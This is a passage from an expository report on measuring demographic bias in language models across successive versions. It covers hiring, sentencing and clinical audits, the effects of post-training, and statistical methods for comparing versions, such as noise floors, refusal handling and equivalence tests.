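The evidence that OpenAI's models reached neutrality is weaker than the evidence that they stopped favoring White names. GPT-5.4 mini's race gap could be anywhere from 0.48 points in favor of Black applicants to 0.21 in favor of White ones, and its difference from GPT-4o mini is only weakly significant (p ≈ 0.03). The researchers also switched off its reasoning, the text a model generates before answering, so an employer who left reasoning on might get a different gap.

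GPT-5.4 mini's gap was near zero even though its decision changed with the name in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The changes almost canceled out, with 871 favoring White applicants and 904 favoring Black applicants. Many of these decisions may have been so close that any edit to the text would have changed them. Some names might also have made a favorable decision more or less likely for reasons unrelated to race. Pairs with two White names would show how often decisions change when race stays the same, but the audit had none.

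GPT-oss-120b answered yes for 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt and temperature were the same. This suggests that other conditions differed between the tests. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference, but one possibility is that the hosting service changed how it ran the model.

The size of the reversal also depends on the scale. Llama 3.1 8B's gap is 3.01 percentage points and GPT-3.5 Turbo's is 2.12, but GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 91% of applicants, which left little room for a gap on that scale. In log-odds, GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap is about 0.26, roughly twice Llama's 0.12.

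Finally, a single prompt may not represent how employers use these models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the wording of a job advertisement can reverse the direction of racial bias. Inclusive language led models to favor non-White candidates, and coded language about cultural fit led them to favor White ones. Gao and colleagues left out the text of the advertisements, so their audit could not detect this effect.

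A model with no gap in hiring may still respond strongly to identity in other tasks. *RupeeBias* (2026) tested models' economic guidance for people in India, using prompts that differed only in a demographic identifier. GPT-5.4 mini's answers differed by 28.5% on average, compared with 19.0% for the larger GPT-5.4 and 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. The score measures the size of the differences but not their direction, so it may include random variation as well as bias. Even so, the result does not support calling GPT-5.4 mini neutral in general.

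### Prison sentences

Besides the hiring audit, two comparisons across versions measure decisions. In the emergency-department rerun, GPT-5 showed no improvement over GPT-4o. The other, *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), asked 16 models to sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases.

The study began with 1,100 court documents and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's gender or wealth, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial. It excluded cases in which the detail could legally matter, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. It then estimated how much each detail changed the sentence and counted the significant effects. With temperature at zero, 14 of 15 models had more significant effects than chance would explain. Where gender mattered, models generally gave women lighter sentences, as human judges often do.

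Hu and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's release date and its fairness. But with only 16 models, a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.65 or stronger, so they could have missed a moderate trend. Most of the models were also small or medium-sized and did not reason before answering.

The number of significant effects also depends on how consistently a model answers, because effects are easier to detect when answers vary less. The researchers found that less consistent models had fewer significant biases, and they suggest that randomness may hide bias. If newer models answer more consistently, their counts could rise even if the effects stayed the same size. Tracking the size of each effect across versions would be more informative than tracking the count.

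### Invented people and patients

The other multi-version studies measure what models write in tasks that don't involve a decision. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) repeatedly asked 12 models to "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles" until they had 10,000 distinct personas from each model. Each persona had a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest.

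The researchers then measured how strongly each of the first four traits predicted each of the last four. They used Cramér's $V$, which is 0 when two traits are unrelated and 1 when the association is as strong as possible:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \cdot \min(k-1,\, r-1)}}$$

$\chi^2$ measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the traits were unrelated, $n$ is the number of personas, and $k$ and $r$ are the numbers of categories. Because the interpretation of $V$ depends on the number of categories, the researchers rescaled it so that a score above 1 exceeds the usual threshold for a large association. The table covers five OpenAI models. The last two columns give the average published scores for gender and for ethnicity.

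| Model | All 16 combinations | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 1.06 |

The overall score fell until GPT-4o and then rose past its starting point. The early fall agrees with OpenAI's study of user names, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's stories contained far more gender stereotypes than those of later models. That study ended before GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, so it can't confirm the rise. Model size also affects the score. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of its generation, scored 0.71, the same as GPT-4.

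A higher score doesn't always mean more stereotyping, because $V$ doesn't show the direction of a difference. If a model makes 40% of men and 20% of women engineers, $V$ is 0.22, and it stays the same if those percentages are swapped. Something like this may have happened with GPT-5, which gave IT jobs to 16% of its gay personas and 22% of its lesbian personas, compared with an average of 3.7% of lesbian personas in GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 models. The word "diverse" in the prompt may also push newer models toward unexpected combinations. Cao and colleagues show convincingly that the associations changed from one model to the next, but not that GPT-5 would treat people less fairly.

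In another comparison of generated text, the trend depended on the scoring tool. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026) used several automatic tools to score what models from GPT-2 to GPT-5 wrote about women and about men. On Detoxify, which rates toxicity, the difference between women and men rose steadily over four generations, from −0.06 standard deviations to 0.10, 0.30 and 0.54. On Regard, the difference changed sign twice, going from 0.17 to 0.06, −0.42 and 0.33.

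In medicine, *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* repeated a method that Zack and colleagues had used on GPT-4, so the patients that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 invented can be compared with GPT-4's. The table shows for how many of 18 medical conditions a group's share of the invented patients differed from American statistics by more than 20 percentage points.

| Model | Race | Gender |
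|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

In both newer models, the median excess of Black patients was also more than double GPT-4's 15 points. The researchers suggest that reasoning may strengthen stereotypes, since DeepSeek-R1 mentioned links between diseases and groups as it chose patients. But they took the GPT-4 figures from the earlier paper instead of running GPT-4 again, and their prompts specified a US population. Neither newer model is a direct successor to GPT-4. The results give no sign of improvement, but they are weak evidence that reasoning increased the bias.

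### What post-training changes

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal in hiring to post-training, but they tested only finished models. A more direct test of post-training's effect is to compare a base model, which has had only the initial training on text, with the assistant its developer made from it.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, did this for ten pairs of models from three developers (Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI). Each model chose between two candidates for a job in 70,800 comparisons, covering 177 occupations. A block on every résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and whether they reported a disability. The two candidates also differed in qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects:

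$$\ln\frac{P_A}{P_B} = \sum_{t} \beta_t\,(t_A - t_B) + \sum_{q} \gamma_q\,(q_A - q_B) + \lambda\,(o_A - o_B)$$

The left side is the log-odds of choosing candidate A over candidate B. Each $\beta_t$ is the effect of one demographic trait $t$, each $\gamma_q$ is the effect of one qualification $q$, and the last term accounts for which résumé came first.

Wang and colleagues report that post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disability by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the base models' effects were tiny. The first two columns of the table show the coefficients converted into the chance that a model picks a woman over an equally qualified man, a Black candidate over an equally qualified White candidate, or a candidate with a disability over an equally qualified candidate without one.

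| Candidate | Chance, base | Chance, post-trained | Years of education, base | Years of education, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 50.6% | 53.2% | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Black | 50.5% | 52.4% | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% | −1.6 | −0.9 |

Post-training also increased the weight on every qualification, by 235% to 352%. Base models choose almost at random, and a model that becomes less random will respond more strongly to everything on the résumé. The last two columns therefore divide each demographic effect by the effect of one more year of education. Relative to education, however, the advantages for women and Black candidates hardly grew, and the penalty for disability shrank by nearly half. Dividing by the effect of grades, skills or work experience instead gives changes in the same directions, although the advantages grow somewhat more. All of these ratios are imprecise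 because the base models' effects are small.

Both scales are useful. When two candidates are equally qualified, demographic traits affect models' choices more after post-training, which matches the paper's title. But the results suggest that post-training reduced the weight models give disability relative to merit.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of ten models from ten developers. Each model chose between two applicants, and the researchers varied the traits of one of them. They used names to convey race and gender, and graduation year to convey age. The table gives each trait's effect, in percentage points, on how often models chose the applicant whose traits varied.

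| Trait | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Black name | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Female name | +2.0 | +3.1 |
| Over 40 | −2.1 | −5.7 |

The shift against older applicants was the most consistent, appearing in eight of the ten models. It also appeared when models rated one applicant at a time, though it was only 0.075 points on a ten-point scale. The shift toward Black applicants came almost entirely from Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4.

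Those two shifts may not reflect a change in racial preference. The models had to answer with the chosen applicant's name, and the base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 gave no weight to how well an applicant's job title matched the vacancy. A base model that isn't comparing applicants may pick whichever name is more common in its training text. This could explain why both base models had gaps of about 7 points against Black names, and why those gaps would vanish once post-training taught the models to compare applicants.

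Bone and colleagues also found that qualifications explained 9.3% of the variation in decisions in base models and 16.5% in post-trained ones, while the share explained by demographic traits barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.6%. This fits the reading of Wang and colleagues' data in which post-training mainly makes models respond to qualifications.

The two studies had different results on race. Wang and colleagues found that post-training increased the advantage for Black candidates, whereas Bone and colleagues found no consistent shift. The results differed even for Olmo 3, which both studies tested. In Bone and colleagues' test, the 32-billion-parameter base model favored Black names by 2.0 points, and the advantage disappeared after post-training. Wang and colleagues examined the internal activity of a model of the same size and found that post-training strengthened the label "Black" as an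 influence toward choosing a candidate.

The cue may explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues stated race outright, and post-training may change how a model responds to an explicit mention of race but not to names. Bone and colleagues also used a slightly later post-trained version of Olmo, and internal activity differs from a decision. Testing the same pairs of models with both names and labels would show whether the cue is responsible. Each study found its clearest disadvantage on a trait the other did not examine, so adding age to one test and disability to the other would also help.

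On average, the base models slightly favored Black candidates in one study and showed almost no preference either way in the other. Neither result supports the idea that models learn a general preference for White applicants from text and that post-training then reverses it. But none of these models dates from 2023, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's base model may have been different.

Olmo's developer also published versions from several stages of post-training, which helped Bone and colleagues find when the shift on age happened. The penalty for being over 40 rose from 5.1 to 10.1 points during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and changed little afterward. The weight on qualifications also rose most during this stage, so a developer can't simply skip it, although different examples might produce a smaller age penalty. This evidence comes from only one model.

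A shift that many models share can do more harm than the same average shift spread unevenly across models. An applicant rejected by one employer's model because of age would have less chance of finding another employer whose model decides differently. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the competitor. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%, mostly because the models came to agree about qualifications. Among the post-trained models, the rate was 20.1% for applicants over 40 and 14.5% for younger ones.

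### What system cards add

Developers have better access to their old models than outside researchers do, so their system cards would be a natural place to publish the same fairness measure for every release. In its summary, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the two models "perform similarly to our previous models" on prompts about several topics, including "bias and integrity". Anthropic says the same of Claude Sonnet 5.

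These statements suggest that Anthropic saw no large change on its own prompts. They don't give the size of any gap between groups, so they can't be compared with the hiring results. Repeated statements of similarity can also hide a gradual change. If a gap grew by half a point with each release, every model would look much like the one before it, but after six releases the gap would be three points larger.

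OpenAI's study of user names is an example of a more useful comparison because it scored six models with the same method. OpenAI could extend it by running its newest models on the same requests and names, with GPT-4o still rating the answers. That would show whether the improvement after GPT-3.5 Turbo has lasted, but only in answers to users, not in decisions about applicants or patients.

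## What must hold before two versions' scores can be compared

Many of the differences between versions described so far have an explanation other than bias, such as a higher acceptance rate, a different reasoning setting or more consistent answers. Psychologists have a similar problem when they give one questionnaire to two groups of people. They use the term "measurement invariance" for the condition under which the two groups' scores are comparable.

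### Measurement invariance

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take their definition from a 1993 paper by Meredith:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\; g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

$X$ is the score, $\xi$ is the hidden quantity that the test should measure, $g$ is the group, and $F$ is the distribution of scores. Applied to model versions, the equation means that two versions with the same amount of bias must have the same chance of getting any given score. A simpler version of the idea treats the score as a straight line plus noise:

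$$X = \alpha + \lambda\,\xi + \varepsilon$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average score of a model with no bias, $\lambda$ is how much the score rises with each unit of bias, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. If either $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ differs between two versions, their scores can differ even when their bias is the same. For example, a model that recognizes more of the test cases and behaves better on them has a lower $\lambda$.

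Psychologists estimate $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ for each group from the answers of many people. An auditor comparing two versions has only two subjects, so the practical approach is to check the known causes of a change in $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ one at a time.

Researchers with data on thousands of models can look directly for test questions that favor some models over others of similar ability. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) searched five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning for questions that some model families, such as Llama or Qwen, answered unusually well for their overall ability. They then rescored the models on the half of the questions where these differences were smallest. The overall rankings barely changed, but many pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of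 each other switched places. On four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of these pairs switched, compared with 11% to 25% when the researchers picked half of the questions at random. Small differences between bias scores may also depend on the choice of cases, though this study did not test bias.

In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) applied the idea of invariance to bias scores, comparing languages instead of versions. Ten models rated stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences in English and seven other languages, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference. The average score was 0.536 in English, and all ten models averaged lower in every other language. But the scores of individual sentences were as far from 0.5 as in English, and a sentence's English score predicted its translated score poorly (a correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.48 when Kumar only reworded the English). The lower averages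 therefore don't establish that the models are less biased in the other languages, since the models may have preferences of similar strength in a different pattern, which cancel out more in the average.

An auditor can correlate a label's effect on each case in the old version with its effect on the same case in the new one. Correlating two runs of the old version gives the value to expect if nothing had changed. If the average gap shrinks and the correlation between versions is far below that value, the new version may respond to the label just as strongly but in different cases.

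### The noise floor

A score that ignores the direction of differences is above zero even for a model with no bias. The bias score in the 2024 emergency study is of this kind. Suppose a model rates 50% of patients as urgent, the label has no effect, and each answer is as random as a coin toss. With $n = 500$ cases, the labeled and control rates will still differ by chance, and the average size of the difference is

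$$E\,|\text{gap}| = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.80 \times 0.0316 \approx 2.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

This is an upper bound for paired cases, provided that nothing else changes between the two sets of answers. A real model almost always rates crushing chest pain as urgent and a sprained finger as non-urgent. The labeled and control versions contain the same patients, so these clear cases add almost no noise to the difference. The noise comes from cases on which the model contradicts itself. If $f$ is the share of answers that change when someone runs the same text twice, a formula that Kumar gives becomes

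$$E\,|\text{gap}| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2f}{\pi n}}$$

Finding the true floor requires repeated runs, because $f$ can't be worked out from a single run. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 16 clinical vignettes ten times each and compared every pair of runs. The model's decision differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled substances, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The table shows the average gap these rates would produce in a 500-case test if the model had no bias.

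| Answers that change between identical runs | Average gap from noise alone |
|---|---|
| 50% (coin tosses) | 2.5 points |
| 23.7% (noisiest of the six models) | 1.7 points |
| 8.7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 1.1 points |
| 2.5% (steadiest of the six models) | 0.6 points |

The triage bias scores that Omar and colleagues reported for nine models in 2024 ranged from 0.7% to 2.3%. All nine are below the upper bound, and seven are within the range that the six models' noise would produce. Averaging over 23 labels doesn't lower this noise floor, because the score takes absolute values before averaging. The nine models may have been less noisy than these six, so some of the triage differences could be real, but we can't tell from the scores alone. On mental health, eight of the nine scores were 6.5% or higher, far more than this kind of noise could explain.

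The later *Nature Medicine* version of the study did include repeated runs. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, the team ran 100 of the vignettes five times on each of the nine models, and the results did not differ significantly between repetitions. This shows that the overall rates were fairly stable, but individual answers could still have changed often if the changes cancelled out. The same data could be used to calculate $f$ for each model.

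A difference in noise between versions can look like a difference in bias. If the old version changed 23.7% of its answers between runs and the new version changed 2.5%, the average score would fall from 1.7 to 0.6 points with no bias in either. Such differences are plausible, since *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that small variations in computation affect a model less when its probabilities are close to 0 or 1. A newer model that is more certain of its answers would therefore have a lower score from noise alone.

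Researchers can also measure the floor directly by running the control cases again. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) did this for five models, and the rates moved by an average of 1.1 percentage points on a triage test and 1.7 points on BBQ, the stereotype benchmark. But two runs may not be enough. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports that 5.37% of results changed between two runs, and notes that a temporary service fault during one run would have looked the same as ordinary noise.

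The share of discordant pairs is also a poor way to track bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no decision, the expected share in a given case is

$$d = \frac{f_0 + f_1}{2} + \delta^2$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the rates at which the control and labeled answers change between identical runs, and $\delta$ is the label's effect on the chance of "yes". If a label raises that chance from 50% to 60% in every case, the gap is 10 points, but the share of discordant pairs is only 1 point above the noise. A model whose decisions change no more often than its noise floor could therefore still be substantially biased. The signed gap is a better measure because it includes the full effect of the label and averages zero when there is none.

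### Decoding and reasoning settings

Setting the temperature to zero reduces noise but doesn't always remove it. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' test, three of four models on the researchers' own computer became fully consistent, while a model hosted by another company still changed 2.3% of its answers. The remaining noise can differ between versions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two OpenAI models as judges of other models' answers. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o mini and its successor GPT-4.1 mini changed their decisions about equally often (13.3% and 13.9%). At zero, the rates were 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

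A temperature of zero also changes what the test measures. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of accepting a White applicant and a 49% chance of accepting an equally qualified Black applicant. At zero it always gives the more likely answer, so it accepts the White applicant and rejects the Black applicant every time, and a 2-point difference becomes a 100-point difference. If the chances are 90% and 60%, it accepts both applicants every time and the difference disappears. An audit at zero is therefore informative about a hiring tool that runs at zero, but less so about one that runs at a higher temperature.

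Turning reasoning on can change a model's decisions as much as a new version does. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including several models with reasoning both on and off. In one set of cases, Q-Pain, clinicians describe a patient and ask whether to offer an opioid. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered an opioid 9 to 13 percentage points less often with reasoning on than with it off.

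The differences between groups changed much less. Only one change was significant after correction for multiple tests. When names conveyed race, the difference in DeepSeek's pain ratings between Black and White men shifted by 0.21 points on a ten-point scale, against Black men. The differences for Asian men, Asian women and Hispanic men shifted the same way, by 0.15 to 0.16 points. Every comparison used the same White male patients, so the likely cause is a change in how the model rated those patients.

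Vohra and Ravikiran reran part of their hiring audit on two models with reasoning on. The ratings advantage for Black applicants shrank by nearly 90%, although the confidence intervals with and without reasoning overlapped. They could not turn reasoning off for Gemini 3.1 Pro because Google's service didn't allow it. When an auditor can't match the settings of two versions, an employer can still learn from the comparison what will happen after a switch, but not whether the new model or the new setting caused any change.

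### Refusals and unusable answers

Most audits drop answers that don't contain a readable decision. This is harmless if the missing answers are few and unrelated to the trait, but otherwise it can create or hide a gap. Suppose the old version of a model recommends a mental health assessment for 50% of unhoused patients and 30% of housed ones. The new version would make the same decisions, but it declines to answer in 20% of the unhoused cases, all of which would have led to a recommendation. The rate among the remaining unhoused cases is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, so the measured gap falls from 20 points to 7.5.

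To avoid this error, an auditor can report refusals separately for each group and calculate the gap twice, counting refusals first as "yes" and then as "no". In the example, the gap would be between 0 and 20 points, so the auditor couldn't tell from the data whether it had changed.

Refusals are common in some tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues in which leading models had refusal rates near 30% on standard psychological questionnaires. Unusable answers are rare in recent decision tests. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, 0.4% of requests still had no usable answer after a second try.

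Young and Matthews had only 70 invalid answers out of 58,080, but all 70 came from configurations with reasoning on or set to high. In most of these, the model reached its output limit before answering. To check whether failures were more common for some groups, the researchers randomly shuffled the failures among the eight race and sex combinations within each case. The real distribution was no more uneven than the shuffled ones, but with so few failures, this check could have detected only a large imbalance. It would be more informative for a version that fails or refuses more often.

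### Control rates and ceilings

A new version may recommend more of something for everyone, as in this invented example:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Control cases | 10% | 60% |
| Labeled cases | 50% | 93% |
| Gap | 40 points | 33 points |
| Log-odds difference | 2.20 | 2.18 |

Bias has fallen by about a sixth when measured by the gap, but has hardly changed when measured by the log-odds difference. Both results are correct. The gap matters to a hospital that has to provide the assessments, because the label adds 33 per 100 patients in the new version instead of 40. The log-odds difference is more useful for judging whether the label influences both versions equally, assuming that a label adds a fixed amount to the log-odds whatever the starting point. Publishing the control and labeled rates lets readers calculate either measure.

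When the labeled rate is 100%, neither the percentage-point gap nor the log-odds works well. The gap can't exceed 100 minus the control rate, so if every labeled patient gets an assessment and the control rate rises from 60% to 90%, the gap falls from 40 points to 10, however strong the label's influence. The log-odds of an observed 100% are infinite. If a model answers "indicated" in all 500 labeled cases, its true rate could be anywhere above about 99.4%, so its true log-odds could be anything above about 5.1.

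A rate of 100% has infinite log-odds, which statisticians often avoid by adding half an answer to each count. The log-odds are then 6.9 for 500 out of 500 but 5.3 for 100 out of 100, so the result depends on the number of cases as well as the model. GPT-5's reported rate of 100% for several LGBTQIA+ labels has this problem. Even if we knew the control rate, we could tell that the labels had a strong effect but not how strong it was.

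A question that detects bias well in one model version may be nearly useless for the next, because models can reach a ceiling on different questions. On Q-Pain, nine of the 17 configurations that Young and Matthews tested offered the White male patient an opioid in at least 95% of responses, which left little room for any other patient to be offered one more often. The share of responses that recommended the high dose for him ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations.

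In a pilot, the researchers included the patient's own pain rating in each case. Two of the four models repeated that number every time, so the test could not have found a difference between groups for those two models.

Auditors can reduce ceiling effects by choosing cases where both versions give mixed answers, but they must use the same cases for both. Where a provider reveals the probability of each answer, auditors can record that probability instead of a yes or no, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude 2.0. This would reveal even a shift from 99% to 99.9%.

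### Test cases in the training data

If a developer trains a new version on text that includes the test, the version may learn the expected answers. This raises the score on a test of medical knowledge, but on a bias test it would probably shrink the gap between groups, because the model would give every patient the same memorized answer.

Young and Matthews used public cases from Q-Pain, which has been online since 2021, and six cases they wrote themselves and kept unpublished until after the test. They argue that exposure to Q-Pain would affect every group equally, since they inserted the race and sex themselves. Exposure is therefore unlikely to create a gap between groups, but it could still hide one. Most models showed little sign of having memorized the answers. Q-Pain's expert answer is always to offer the low dose, but the share of responses that matched it ranged from 5% to 85%.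 The researchers found no consistent bias in either set, but six cases are too few for a useful comparison with the 50 from Q-Pain, and the two sets also differ in ways other than whether they were public.

Comparing public cases with private ones works best if an auditor writes all the cases first and splits them at random into a public half and a private half. The following invented gaps show how to use the two halves:

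| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cases | 20 points | 8 points | −12 |
| Private cases | 20 points | 18 points | −2 |

If the 10-point difference between the two changes is too large to be chance, the most likely explanation is that the new version learned the public cases. Each test sends the private half to the provider, so it doesn't stay private forever. An auditor can ask the provider to guarantee that it won't train on the private half, and can replace some of the cases each year.

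### Testing whether a gap has changed

After addressing these problems, an auditor still has to decide whether a change is larger than chance alone would produce. The hiring audit by Gao and colleagues reports enough detail to show how. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap of 2.12 points is $(b-c)/N$, where $b = 953$ is the number of pairs in which it accepted only the White applicant, $c = 443$ is the number in which it accepted only the Black applicant, and $N = 24{,}024$ is the total number of pairs. Pairs in which it accepted both applicants raise both groups' rates equally, so they cancel out.

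McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If race made no difference, each of the 1,396 discordant pairs would be equally likely to go either way, so about 698 would favor the White applicant. The test measures how far the counts are from an even split:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{509^2}{1{,}396} \approx 186$$

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a realistic explanation for this gap.

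On this test, a gap can be significant in one version and not in another even if its size has not changed. Claude 3 Haiku favored Black names by 0.35 points, which was not significant ($\chi^2 = 3.0$), and Claude Haiku 4.5 favored them by 0.70 points, which was ($\chi^2 = 28$). These results do not show that Anthropic's small model became biased between the two versions. The older model's true gap could also have been 0.70 points, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.73 points in favor of Black names to 0.02 in favor of White ones.

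The right test is of the difference between the two gaps. The standard error of each gap comes from its discordant pairs:

$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/N}}{N} \qquad\qquad z = \frac{\text{gap}_{\text{new}} - \text{gap}_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{SE_{\text{new}}^2 + SE_{\text{old}}^2}}$$

For the two Claude models, the change is −0.35 points with a standard error of 0.24, so $z = -1.5$ and $p \approx 0.15$. The data don't establish a change. The table gives this result and two others, all calculated from the audit's counts. A negative change means a shift toward Black names.

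| Versions compared | Change in gap | Standard error | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini | −2.73 | 0.20 | < 0.001 |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.4 mini | +0.47 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.35 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

This formula treats the versions' errors as unrelated, although both versions judged the same applicants. An auditor with access to every answer could subtract the old version's result from the new one's within each pair and calculate the standard error from those differences. That would usually be more precise, because versions tend to agree on which cases are close. Gao and colleagues ran each model once, so neither method accounts for variation from day to day.

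A non-significant change doesn't prove that two versions are the same, so an auditor who wants to claim stability needs an equivalence test. For the Claude models, the test rules out a change of more than $0.35 + 1.645 \times 0.24 \approx 0.74$ points. The two models would count as equivalent with a margin of one point, but the test would be inconclusive with a margin of half a point. The same calculation for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini gives 0.83 points, so that change is smaller than one point even though it is statistically significant.

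Most clinical tests are too small to track changes of this size. If 8% of pairs are discordant in each version, a test with 500 cases can reliably detect a change of about 5 points in the gap. Detecting a one-point change would take about 12,500 cases.

### A protocol for comparing versions

The following steps combine these checks.

1. Before collecting any answers, choose the main comparison and set an equivalence margin, the smallest change that would matter in practice. A margin of one point on a triage question means that one patient in 100 would get a different priority. Use the margin to decide how many cases the test needs.

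2. Run the old snapshot alongside the new version, even if answers from an earlier audit exist. Mix the requests to both versions in random order and record the time of each one, so that a temporary fault or an unannounced change to the service is less likely to affect only one of them. Use the same prompts for both. *Measured or Real?* (2026) recommends comparing models within each prompt setting, on a set of prompts that all the models share.

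3. Repeat the control cases and the labeled cases several times, on different days, at the temperature and reasoning setting that the hospital or employer will use. Calculate the noise floor for each question and each version. Five runs reduce the noise without removing it. When Bellibatlu and colleagues took the majority decision of five runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, 61% of the original floor remained.

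4. Include a private set of equivalent cases, split at random from the public ones, and compare the change in the gap on the two sets.

5. Plant known disparities to check that the analysis can find them. In a copy of the hiring data, for example, changing 240 rejections of White applicants to acceptances should raise the gap by one point. Kumar did something similar with stereotype scores, adding shifts of known size. The analysis found 94% of shifts of 0.06 but only 19% of shifts of 0.02, about the size of many of the real differences. Kumar also describes three common programming errors that erase real differences and make a biased model look fair, and a planted disparity can expose errors of this kind. Changing the data tests only the analysis, so Kumar also put a sentence asserting that stereotypes are true before every item, to see whether the models' scores would rise. A newer version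 might ignore such a sentence, which would make a smaller rise hard to interpret.

6. Report the control rate, the labeled rate and the refusals for each version, then test the difference between the gaps and compare it with the margin. If the conclusion changes between percentage points and log-odds, report both.

7. Save every request and reply, along with the model name that the server returned, the provider, the date, the temperature, the reasoning setting, the standing instructions and the numerical precision. Young and Matthews did this for nearly all of their second study and fixed one provider for each model. The answers they bought from commercial services cost less than $15 in total, so for a test of this size the cost of repeated runs is no reason to skip them.

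A comparison may fail one of these checks because the old snapshot is gone, one version answers "yes" to everything, or the noise is larger than the margin. *Measured or Real?* concludes that when the data can't support a comparison of two models, the auditor should decline to make one and report that as the result.
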